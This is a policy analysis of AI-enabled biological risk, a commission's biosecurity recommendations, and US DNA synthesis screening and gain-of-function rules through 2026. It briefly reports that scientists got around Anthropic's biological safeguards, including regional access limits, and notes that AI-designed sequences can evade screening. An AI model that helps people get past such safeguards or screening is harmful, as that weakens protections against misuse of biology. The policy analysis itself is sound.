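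According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. The episode suggests that trained biologists value the restricted help enough to go to some trouble for it, but it is not evidence of weapons work.

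Even so, the evidence on experts consists mostly of company judgments. No trial like the one in Boston has compared experienced virologists with and without a model, and few people would want the results of a realistic one made public. Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new weapons. The threshold used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks company policies. Now a model meets it only if the model could in practice replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so a finding that a model falls below the threshold may be less reassuring than before.

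An outside analysis, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that require a great deal of human work. These tests are probably more realistic than automated ones, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. Anthropic does report weaknesses in its models, and says that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks, which limits how far it could stand in for a human expert.

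### Experts with design tools

The staff worried most about experts using design tools, and the best later assessment of that risk is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The Department of Defense, rather than the commission, requested the study under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission had sponsored a separate National Academies workshop, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024). The 2025 study still had some links to the commission. Commissioner Alexander Titus and an employee of Ginkgo Bioworks sat on the committee that wrote it, and another commissioner, Dawn Meyerriecks, was one of its reviewers.

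The committee examined three uses of AI tools, in order of increasing difficulty. It found that existing tools could design toxins, but the harm would probably stay local because toxins don't spread from person to person. The tools might help make an existing pathogen more harmful by predicting a few specific features, but they lacked the data to model how a disease works as a whole. No tool could design a virus from scratch. The committee stressed that someone would still have to make and test any design, and that AI tools do not necessarily help with that work.

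This picture is more precise than the staff's and in some ways less alarming. The staff wrote that experts could use the tools to "design more harmful pathogens", but did not distinguish a poison that might kill people in one building from a virus that might cause a pandemic. They were right about screening, since AI-designed sequences can escape some of the checks that DNA makers now use.

Part of the committee's assessment was soon out of date. The committee had named the design of a virus from scratch as the development that would matter most, and a simple version of it arrived within a year. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used genome language models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that several of the resulting viruses worked. These viruses are small, cannot infect people and belong to a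 family that biologists know unusually well. The scientists used a known member of that family as a guide, and their work is still a long way from producing a new human pathogen.

The committee expected its assessment to become outdated and proposed an "if-then" strategy. Officials would monitor which data became available, because models need relevant data before they can gain a capability. If someone assembled a good collection linking viral sequences to how dangerous the viruses are, for example, officials would start testing whether models could design such traits. The committee also urged the government to fund large, public, AI-ready biological datasets and to treat them as strategic assets. The commission's final report took up the recommendation on datasets at length. Its proposed Web of Biological Data has no comparable trigger for testing, although a project that gathers federal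 data in one place would be a natural place for one.

### Amateurs with design tools, and the agents that run them

The staff thought amateurs would probably be unable to use design tools. They briefly considered a chatbot that would operate the tools for a user and judged it "still far from a reality", but noted in the same sentence that a company had already announced one. They identified the company in an endnote as the drug developer Recursion, and were reassured that only its employees could use the product.

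AI agents have changed more than anything else in the table. These are language models that can take actions, such as running software, and use the results to decide what to do next. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents in biology, many agents have now been built specifically for the field, and general models such as GPT-5 also do well with the right tools. *BioFirewall* reports that in these tests the agents beat the median human expert at tasks that included designing pieces of DNA that fit together, and that a laboratory robot then followed instructions written by a model and produced DNA with the intended sequence.

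Given that result, a repeat of the Boston trial with agents could have a different outcome. Many beginners in the trial got stuck at the DNA task because their chatbots invented sequences. An agent that can run the proper software should make fewer such mistakes, and agents now design pieces of DNA better than the typical expert. They would not help much with sterile technique, however.

There are also more tools for agents to use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most of the tools have nothing to do with pathogens, so the count measures how fast the field is growing rather than how dangerous it is.

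None of these results show that an amateur can make a weapon. *BioFirewall* reports that links between design software and automated laboratories are usually still simulations or trial runs. According to *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), existing tests mostly measure whether a model has dangerous knowledge or can use a tool for a side task. They don't measure whether an agent can improve a harmful design over many rounds, so that risk "remains unquantified". *ABC-Bench* compared agents with human experts, but nobody has reported what a beginner could achieve with the same agents and a real laboratory.

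The two-by-two table no longer fits very well. It treats language models and design tools as separate products with separate users, but an agent can give one user access to both. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants at a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists in Washington, including officials from the commission, still distinguished wider access through language models from greater power through design tools, but several wanted to test whole systems as people use them rather than one model at a time.

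The participants' main complaint was that testing lags behind the technology. One noted that the research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022. The Federation's report has the same problem. It came out in January 2026 but records a discussion held before the Boston trial began and before OpenAI issued its High rating. It still describes AI's help in this area as marginal and acknowledges that many of the most serious dangers remain speculative.

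### The low rank of misuse in the final report

In its interim report of December 2023, the commission made protection against misuse one of three pillars, a choice the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University noted with approval. None of the final report's six pillars is about misuse.

Most of the evidence available when the commission published its final report in April 2025 was reassuring. The RAND study had found no effect, and the National Academies had just reported that design tools could not produce a pandemic virus. Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 came a month after the report and OpenAI's High rating three months after it, so the commissioners could not have known about either. Making AI-designed pathogens the report's leading concern would have gone beyond the evidence.

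The commissioners knew that the evidence was thin, because their own staff had written so. A low rank is harder to defend for a risk that hardly anybody has measured than for one that people have measured and found to be small, especially when measuring it is cheap by the report's standards. The Boston trial needed one laboratory, 153 participants and eight weeks, while the commissioners asked for $5 billion for the challenge to make biology predictable.

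Later evidence undermines the reasons the staff gave for not worrying about misuse, most clearly the beliefs that experts gain nothing dangerous from language models and that amateurs cannot use design tools. It does not show that misuse deserves more attention than competition with China. The belief about amateurs was already hard to reconcile with the commissioners' prediction that engineering biology will soon be as easy as using a computer. If the commissioners are right, lack of skill will soon stop holding amateurs back as it did in 2024, which would make both preventing misuse and competing with China more urgent.

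## The recommendation on preventing harm and what came of it

The commission makes its main proposal on misuse and accidents in *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, section 4.4 of its final report. The commissioners argue that American rules on dangerous biology burden researchers and that nobody knows how much the rules improve safety. They suggest that a new body in the Department of Commerce take over many of these rules. Congress had not created such a body by late November 2026, but the White House has rewritten the rules on synthetic DNA and on high-risk research, both of which the commissioners had criticized as slow and out of date.

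### Blunt tools, scattered authority and old rules

The commissioners start with the moratorium, a general halt to a kind of research. Scientists called for one in the early days of genetic engineering and then spent years working out an oversight system with the government. The commissioners mention the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments as a recent parallel. They object that researchers lose time, money and public trust when a halt is unexpected.

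The other tool is a list of dangerous germs and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold listed germs or toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. This works well for known dangers such as anthrax, but badly for an organism nobody has seen before, or for a new protein that is as poisonous as a listed toxin but has a different sequence.

NSCEB adds that the government does not routinely check whether either tool works, so it cannot tell how much innovation it loses or how much safety it gains. This is probably the section's most useful criticism, but it also weakens the commissioners' own claim that the system puts an "undue burden" on researchers, because they have no measurement of that burden either.

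The commissioners give more concrete evidence that authority is scattered. Several agencies inspect the same laboratory and ask the same questions on different timetables. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FBI and the White House share responsibility for synthetic DNA policy. The commissioners found that many of the agencies involved regard biosafety and biosecurity as peripheral to their main work, so they have little reason to fix the gaps.

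The government has also been slow to update its rules. It took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening and 10 years to modernize its oversight of research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The commissioners describe the screening standards as voluntary as of February 2025, which is only partly right. In a framework issued the previous year, the government had already told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the federal health preparedness agency. But no federal law required the companies themselves to screen.

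### The body the commissioners suggested

Recommendation 4.4a is very general. It asks Congress to make the executive branch promote work in biotechnology that is "safe, secure, and responsible", and almost any executive order on the subject would satisfy it. The commissioners offer the new body as "one solution". They chose Commerce because it promotes innovation, focuses on security, and includes NIST, which has long experience in measurement and standards.

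The body would have five tasks:

1. **Find new risks and gaps in oversight.** Its staff would test equipment and "advanced tools" in a laboratory, hold forums with scientists, and run a whistleblower channel and a no-fault system for reporting concerns.
2. **Pay for research on safety.** It would fund difficult projects quickly, in the manner of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. One aim is "biosecurity by design", which could mean, for example, engineering a microbe that dies outside the laboratory.
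3. **Spread good practice.** It would standardize best practices across the agencies that fund research, and help train biosafety and biosecurity staff.
4. **Bring the rules together.** It would immediately modernize the Select Agent Program and enforce gene synthesis screening. It would also set up a licensing system for all laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest levels of containment.
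5. **Work with other countries.** It would improve shared standards and exchange technical advances that help prevent misuse.

The second task addresses a gap in the market. A company that invents a better way to detect dangerous DNA orders bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. The commissioners want the government to work with researchers to build such tools as well as issue requirements, and few people in industry or biosecurity would disagree.

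AI has a small part in the recommendation. The commissioners name AI-powered protein design, gene editing and gene synthesis as reasons that policies built around access to known pathogens must change. Under the second task, the body could fund machine learning to assess how worrying an unfamiliar sequence or organism is. Such a model might predict that a protein is toxic even though it resembles nothing on a list. Under the fourth task, the body would help other agencies with cybersecurity policies that involve "biological algorithms and data".

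In the five tasks, AI appears as a safety tool and as something to protect from hackers. None mentions testing AI models for dangerous abilities, although an ambitious director could count a biological design tool among the "advanced tools" to test. The two critical-infrastructure bills of September 2026 would advance part of the cybersecurity work, but Legal 500's summary of them does not mention biological algorithms.

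### What became of the earlier proposals

The commission and its staff had been more specific about AI a year earlier. In the misuse pillar of the December 2023 interim report, the commissioners wrote that nobody had codified best practices for DNA synthesis screening or for safeguards inside the machines that make DNA, and that they would look at ways to codify them. They also mentioned monitoring wastewater for early signs of a biological threat.

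In January 2024, NSCEB's White Paper 4, *Policy Options for AIxBio*, added three proposals on oversight and future risk. Congress could authorize NIST, in consultation with the intelligence agencies, to set up an independent group to assess the risks of AI models used in biology. Federal agencies could bring together developers and scientific journals to write guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models and on guardrails for models open to the public. The intelligence agencies could publish a yearly assessment of future threats and countermeasures, with a classified annex if needed. The staff presented all three as ideas the commission was considering as it worked toward official recommendations.

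Four organizations replied jointly in April 2024: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists, the biology program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), they supported most of the staff's ideas but asked for firmer commitments. They wanted the commission to concentrate on pandemics, and singled out AI that makes it easier to revive a virus that no longer circulates and AI that helps create a new or enhanced agent able to start a pandemic. Under their proposal, developers of highly capable models would have to test for at least these dangers before release and reduce any they found.

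This narrow focus was meant to address the fear that safety rules would slow the whole industry. Hopkins and colleagues argue that guarding against a small group of very severe risks would let most AI work in biology proceed unobstructed. This is reasonable for specialized tools, since a model that designs enzymes for detergent has little to do with pandemics. The narrow focus helps less with large language models, because a general chatbot can discuss detergent and viruses equally well, so its developer would have to test it anyway.

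The four organizations agreed that guidance on publication was worth writing but said that relying on it heavily would fail. By the time scientists submit a paper, they have already shared the dangerous information with collaborators and stored it on several devices, often without much security. Journals have also repeatedly asked the government to make these decisions earlier. The organizations therefore wanted officials to review potentially harmful algorithms before anyone funds or starts the work.

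They also disagreed with the staff about what should set the level of oversight. The staff wanted to compare American and rival capabilities so that officials could calibrate oversight "to prevent ceding any competitive advantage". Hopkins and colleagues accepted that the comparison was useful but argued that protecting the public from the worst risks should come first. If a rule would prevent a serious danger but also slow American companies, Chinese progress would be a reason to loosen it under the staff's approach, even though that progress would not reduce the danger.

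The table follows the proposals into section 4.4 and into policy.

| Earlier proposal | What section 4.4 contains | Related law or policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent group under NIST to assess AI models (White Paper 4) | A body that assesses biotechnology risks and tests "advanced tools", with no mention of AI models | The Senate committee's 2027 defense bill would require a framework for assessing models' biological risks; not yet law |
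| Guidance on publishing the code of harmful models (White Paper 4) | General best practices, nothing specific on code | The July 2026 research policy bans purely computational work only if a country or entity of concern takes part |
| Yearly intelligence assessments of AIxBio (White Paper 4) | Continual risk assessment by the new body, no stated role for the intelligence agencies | A House bill would have the Pentagon study adversaries' military biotechnology; not yet law |
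| Best practices for DNA synthesis screening (interim report) | The new body would enforce screening | The White House policy of 5 November 2026 covers federally funded research |
| Safeguards inside DNA-making machines (interim report) | Laboratory tests of equipment | The same policy requires new machines to refuse unapproved jobs |

The ideas about DNA became firmer between 2023 and 2026, while those about AI models became vaguer in section 4.4 and have made less progress since. NIST already had an AI Safety Institute, which section 4.4 mentions, but the commissioners do not assign it the biological testing of models. One could argue in their defense that a second group testing models at NIST would have added to the fragmentation they were complaining about, but they do not make this argument themselves.

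### Gene synthesis screening before November 2026

Screening began as a private initiative. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists made poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002, and in the mid-2000s private groups developed screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily. The paper describes the later steps by government and industry as reactive, much as the commissioners do.

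To screen an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order. Many suppliers follow a common protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, calls this largely an honor system. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a careful company can lose a sale to a careless one. For that reason, he and other suppliers want the government to regulate them.

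AI makes the comparison less reliable. Most screening software looks for resemblance to known sequences, but a design tool can change a protein's sequence considerably while preserving its function, so the software may pass the altered version. The alternative is to screen by predicted function, a much harder scientific problem that is close to the machine learning project the commissioners suggested under their second task.

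The commission's White Paper 3 warned that AI designs might evade screening, and its interim report promised to study best practices, but White Paper 4 contains no option on screening. In their reply, the four organizations asked for a law requiring every supplier to screen every order and customer, whether or not federal money paid for the DNA.

The federal framework of April 2024 was only a partial measure. It had suppliers check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) for sequences of concern, but let them choose their own software, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The framework's requirements were due to change on 13 October 2026.

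On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement arrived 15 months after the order's deadline. In the meantime, people disagreed about what the old framework still required. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" it. But on 2 October 2026, a lawyer still expected its standard to change from resemblance to function on 13 October, and noted that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared, the kind of delay the commissioners had complained about (Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

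### The policy of 5 November 2026

The new national policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening applies to anyone who receives federal life sciences money directly or through another recipient. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Grantees may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To become certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

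For a university biologist, this means ordering a new gene from a certified company, which checks her identity and screens the sequence. If the company flags the order, it notifies the FBI or another federal authority directly. If she buys from an uncertified company, her university may lose its funding immediately, and she or the university could be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. Grantees who falsely claim to comply may also be liable under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

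The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines. The new policy also requires each machine to reject any job that a verified screener has not approved, and it allows offline use only under conditions that NIST has verified. This matters because someone who prints DNA in their own laboratory doesn't place an order that a company could refuse.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and algorithm that define sequences of concern, and send screeners and suppliers test orders that try to evade detection. The government will therefore keep a list, a kind of tool that the commissioners considered likely to become outdated. But a list that NIST updates and tests against realistic evasion is better than one that nobody checks, and the commissioners had found that testing was missing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to ensure that the tests include AI-designed sequences.

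The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will apply fully in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*. Endy and two other specialists also describe what it leaves out:

- **Private money.** Companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals may still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.
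- **Short pieces.** Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the policy ignores sequences under 50 nucleotides, which a determined person could order from several suppliers and join together.
- **Existing machines.** Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but does not require it.
- **Other methods.** Gronvall adds that scientists can alter an organism in many ways without making its DNA from scratch.
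- **Money for NIST.** The institute must do a great deal in a short time, and its duties are subject to available funding.

The exemption for private money is the most serious of these gaps because exploiting it takes no technical skill. A buyer only has to search for a supplier that doesn't check, whereas joining short pieces correctly takes laboratory experience, which was scarce among beginners in the Boston trial. Esvelt hopes that companies required to screen some customers will screen them all. NTI agrees that suppliers with both kinds of customer may do so, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to.

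The policy also does not apply to foreign suppliers that do not sell to American grantees. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to a ChinaTalk article. The article proposes discussing screening in the planned AI talks between Washington and Beijing. Screening would be an easy subject for such talks, since it places little burden on AI developers and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about market pressure. A foreign company that wants American customers may have to meet American standards, and may then find it simpler to screen every customer. This would work better with large exporters than with small firms that sell mainly at home.

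Gronvall argues more broadly that screening is one measure among many, and that the government should also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which, unlike screening, would also help in a natural outbreak. Doing both still makes sense on cost, since screening is much cheaper than a vaccine program.

### The bills to cover everyone

Congress could close the largest gap by regulating suppliers directly. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would:

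1. have the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers;
2. create a "sandbox" at NIST, a controlled setting where officials and companies could try out biosecurity tools and policies;
3. order a review of all federal authority over biosecurity and a plan to streamline it;
4. require the executive branch to start carrying out that plan as far as current law allows.

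The screening duty would apply to every provider that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Of the measures now before Congress, S. 3741 comes closest to recommendation 4.4a. It puts Commerce in charge, gives NIST a sandbox like the one the commissioners suggested under their second task, and begins to consolidate scattered rules, but it would not create the single body they described.

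The bill has unusually wide support. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported it too. AI companies can easily endorse screening because the burden falls mostly on DNA suppliers, but the suppliers also want it. The commission is one of many backers. A summary by the advocacy group ARI (2026) lists the commission's final report, the administration's AI Action Plan, a White House budget memo and the America First Agenda as documents that include gene synthesis screening.

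Agreement on the principle has led to several competing bills. One would have NIST write technical standards, another would require federal agencies to buy only from verified suppliers, and a third has its own screening requirements. Gammack welcomes a state bill in California but warns that companies would struggle with different rules in each state. Hopkins names congressional gridlock and regulatory capture (a regulator coming to serve the companies it oversees) among the remaining obstacles. Capture is a real possibility because established suppliers already screen and would benefit from rules that burden newer competitors.

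The two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative want the sponsors to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and try to pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. A law would last longer than the November policy, which any future president can revise.

### High-risk research and work done only on computers

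The White House replaced a second set of rules in July 2026. The new policy on high-risk life sciences research prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. The term covers work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain results, such as making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread, or helping it escape detection, treatment or vaccines.

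A project that might fit the definition can still get funding, but only after the institution, the government and an independent third-party body have reviewed it. Institutions must check all their proposed and current life sciences research against the criteria. They must also monitor some work that has no federal funding. The penalties resemble those in the November screening policy.

In line with the commissioners' diagnosis, the new rules rely much less on lists of named pathogens than the 2024 policy did. They apply based on what an experiment might produce, so they cover unlisted organisms too. But they ban a whole category of research, and the commissioners considered such halts blunt.

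Scientists have given the policy mixed reviews. Even some who favor tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). This difficulty comes from moving away from lists of germs, which anyone could check. A researcher who studies why a drug stops working against a virus now has to judge whether the study carries a "substantial risk" of producing a resistant strain, and two universities could reach different answers. Institutions that fear losing all their federal money will probably choose the more cautious answer. The commission's no-fault reporting system might have helped by letting researchers raise doubtful cases early.

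The policy's ban covers purely computational research only when a country or other entity of concern takes part. It does not stop an American university from using a federal grant to train a model that predicts how a virus could escape immunity, though it might stop the laboratory experiments that test the model's predictions. If a Chinese institution on the government's list joined the project, the ban could cover the model as well.

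There are good reasons to treat computational work differently from laboratory work. Computer predictions can't infect anyone, most of them are wrong, and vaccine designers need models of how viruses change. A broad rule would also cover thousands of harmless projects. But once a model is published, researchers can copy it indefinitely, so a check at the laboratory stage comes too late to control who has it. The four organizations made this argument for reviewing risky algorithms before the work begins.

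The foreign-participation test does not settle this disagreement, because it depends on who builds a model, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. A dangerous model made entirely by Americans and released online would reach the same foreign laboratories as one made jointly with them. A better test would apply to the small number of models trained to predict how easily a pathogen spreads or how deadly it is, whoever builds them.

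### One agency or several

Some specialists share the commissioners' preference for a single body. The commissioners cite three papers that call for a national agency on biological risk, including one from 2024 by Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, and two colleagues. The Scowcroft Institute published another in January 2025, nine months after it signed the joint reply to the commission.

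The case for one agency rests mainly on attention and expertise. Health department officials also oversee hospitals and medicines, so synthetic DNA is rarely their first priority. It would be the main job of a dedicated agency, whose staff would become experts in it. Laboratories would have one inspection instead of several. A single agency could also license high-containment laboratories regardless of who funds them, which would cover private work that rules tied to federal grants miss. Congress would also know which agency to question if something went wrong.

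The commissioners considered leaving each agency to improve its own rules. The Departments of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security had announced a plan along these lines in December 2024, with separate recommendations for each agency. The commissioners rejected this approach because it would leave the duplication and slow updating in place. The delays in replacing the 2024 framework suggest that they were right to worry about speed. The delays are weaker evidence for a new agency, because the White House itself missed the deadline and a body inside Commerce would still need White House approval for major rules.

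Commerce is also a questionable place to put a safety regulator. The commissioners like its "culture of promoting innovation and economic development", but a department that promotes an industry may hesitate to restrict it. Congress faced this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 it abolished that commission and gave safety regulation to a separate body. The Scowcroft Institute's paper proposes an "independent" authority, which would avoid the conflict more easily than an office inside a Cabinet department.

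The first task conflicts with the fourth in a similar way. The same body would invite scientists to report their mistakes without fear of punishment and would enforce the rules those mistakes might break. American aviation separates these jobs because pilots would be less willing to confide in the regulator that can take away their licenses. They send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A biology agency could make a similar arrangement with an outside organization, but the commissioners do not propose one.

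Moving existing programs would take time and could lose some of what works. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Select Agent Program, and their inspectors can call on colleagues who handle human and animal diseases every day. Commerce would have to hire such people or borrow them. A single agency's bad judgment could also affect every laboratory in the country, whereas separate agencies sometimes catch each other's errors.

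The November screening policy centralizes less than the commissioners wanted. NIST sets the standards and tests the screeners, federal authorities such as the FBI receive reports of suspicious orders, and sanctions are tied to federal funding. This division seems sensible for DNA orders, because standards and testing benefit most from a single expert office, while criminal investigation needs police powers that NIST lacks. The policy does not address duplicate laboratory inspections, where the case for merging programs is stronger.

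S. 3741 would have the government review its biosecurity powers before moving them. That order makes sense, since the commissioners complained that nobody has measured how well the present rules work. But the bill lets the executive branch carry out the resulting plan only within current law, so a new agency with power over private laboratories would probably need another act of Congress.

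## What the security framing did to the biosecurity agenda

Biosecurity specialists could hope to gain from the commission's emphasis on rivalry with China, because Congress cares strongly about China and might pass measures against dangerous pathogens in the same bills as measures for American industry. They could also fear that competition with China would take all the attention and money. The commissioners' own budget and the laws Congress has passed since April 2025 help show which happened.

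### The money for preventing harm

An appendix to the final report gives the five-year cost of each of the 49 recommendations, for a total of $15.142 billion. NSCEB assigns $1.04 billion of this, or 6.9%, to recommendation 4.4a, the only one mainly about preventing harm.

Two smaller items are hard to classify. Recommendation 2.1b ($270 million) would prepare federal regulators for new kinds of products, which could mean spotting dangerous ones or approving them faster. Recommendation 6.2a ($50 million) would support international norms and standards, which could cover biosecurity or make American products easier to sell abroad. If both are counted in full as preventing harm, the share for that purpose rises to 9%.

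| Purpose | Cost over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data, research centers and grand challenges | $8,715 million | 57.6% |
| Investment, factories and market access | $2,285 million | 15.1% |
| Defense and intelligence | $1,412 million | 9.3% |
| Preventing harm (4.4a) | $1,040 million | 6.9% |
| Workforce | $633 million | 4.2% |
| Allies and partners | $470 million | 3.1% |
| Doubtful (2.1b and 6.2a) | $320 million | 2.1% |
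| National coordination | $182 million | 1.2% |
| Restrictions on China | $85 million | 0.6% |

Preventing harm gets a larger share of the money than the report's tone suggests. Recommendation 4.4a is the fourth most expensive of the 49, and it would cost almost three quarters as much as the whole defense chapter. The $5 billion challenge to make biology predictable shrinks every other share, and without it preventing harm would get about 10%.

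However, the dollar amounts in the table are a poor guide to priorities. Restrictions on China come last because a ban costs the government very little, however much it costs companies. Sixteen recommendations have no dollar figure, including the ban on certain Chinese suppliers and the rules on American investment in China. Congress's response to the recommendations is a better guide.

### What Congress enacted

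By 1 January 2026, Congress had acted on 32 provisions that reflected the commission's recommendations, and 21 of these had become law, according to NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). The White House had also taken executive action on nine recommendations. The number of provisions signed into law had reached 26 by May (NSCEB, 2026) and was still 26 in August.

The commission reported in August that 40 recommendations had seen "bipartisan legislative action" in at least one chamber, a much lower bar than enactment. The 26 provisions signed into law reflect 25 recommendations "either in full or in part", the commission said in September. About half of its 49 recommendations therefore have some basis in law, but the part enacted can be small. The Pentagon's new rules on storing biological data, for example, cover only research that it funds entirely.

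The February review gives these totals without naming the provisions. *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), by James Giordano of the National Defense University, counts 17 new biotechnology provisions in the main law involved and describes them in groups. The paper and the act itself are enough to identify nine measures that at least roughly match the commission's recommendations. The table sorts them by the main duty each one creates, whatever reason its sponsors gave. A measure counts as safety only if its main duty is to prevent accidents, misuse or harm to the people affected.

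| Type | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Biotechnology Management Office; Pentagon biotechnology strategy; senior officials for biotechnology | Intelligence sharing on biotechnology threats, which could count as safety |
| Industry | None | Research on industrial biomanufacturing, which could count as defense |
| Data | Rules on storing Pentagon data for AI | None |
| Restrictions on China | BIOSECURE Act | Outbound investment law, since biotechnology came in only through a later Treasury proposal |
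| Safety | None | Guidelines on ethical use |

None of the nine provisions clearly belongs under safety. The ethical guidelines come closest, but they concern how American forces use biotechnology and would do little to stop someone from releasing a pathogen. Counting both the guidelines and the intelligence provision as safety would bring the total to two of nine. These nine are fewer than half of the signed provisions, so the others could include a safety measure.

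Safety measures made more progress at the White House, which rewrote the rules on high-risk research and DNA screening in 2026. The commission's count of executive actions was nine in both January and August, although the research policy came out in July. The commission may already have counted the May 2025 order behind that policy, or it may not have regarded the policy as a result of its work.

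The spending bills for fiscal 2027 allow a fuller comparison, because NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process* lists every item from the House committee that the commission connects with its recommendations. There are 38. By the same sorting rule, four concern safety:

- grants for research on the risks of biotechnology;
- up to $6 million for NIST to develop standards for screening synthetic DNA;
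- technical help with medicines against emerging pathogens;
- a review of whether medical stockpiles take enough account of AI-enabled biological threats.

Six others restrict or examine dealings with China or other foreign rivals, and most of the remaining 28 concern product approval, manufacturing or data. The House committee had approved these items, but they were not yet law. Most are instructions in committee reports, which agencies usually follow even though they are not statutes.

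The screening money is less than 3% of the average of $208 million a year that Recommendation 4.4a would cost. The same House bills set aside at least $60 million for algae and for research on the raw materials of biomanufacturing.

### Why some proposals move faster than others

The defense act for fiscal 2026 passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Few bills on laboratory safety could expect such majorities on their own, so being included in the yearly defense bill helps them greatly.

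The committees that write the defense policy bill mainly oversee the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) reported that in July 2025 a House subcommittee on which Khanna is the senior Democrat added four biotechnology provisions to the bill. Khanna said afterwards that much remained to be done in areas that other committees oversee.

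Most work on preventing harm falls outside the jurisdiction of the armed services committees. The commissioners wanted a new body in the Commerce Department to take over rules that health and agriculture officials now enforce. An armed services committee can order the Pentagon to open an office, but it has to negotiate with several other committees to create a licensing system for civilian laboratories. This obstacle would exist even if every member of Congress cared about biosecurity.

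The intelligence committees add to the effect. AIP notes that the 2026 defense act included that year's Intelligence Authorization Act, which has provisions on AI and biotechnology. NSCEB lists three sections from the Senate committee's earlier version, on Chinese attempts to acquire genomic data, Chinese suppliers to the intelligence agencies, and Chinese investment in American biotechnology. These are reasonable subjects for an intelligence committee, but a safety agenda that depends on such committees will tend to cover dangers from foreign governments and miss those that begin in American laboratories.

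The defense bill can include safety measures that fit the Pentagon's work. The Senate committee's proposed limits on which AI models the Pentagon may buy, for example, would have been harder to pass as a bill to regulate AI companies in general.

### How the arguments and the vocabulary changed

Supporters of safety measures now often present them as advantages over other countries. When the House committee approved provisions on ethical military biotechnology in 2025, Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said that keeping to democratic values "sets the United States apart from our adversaries", according to Capitol Releases. House appropriators asked the Commerce Department what powers it would need to enforce universal DNA screening and "secure the domestic bioeconomy".

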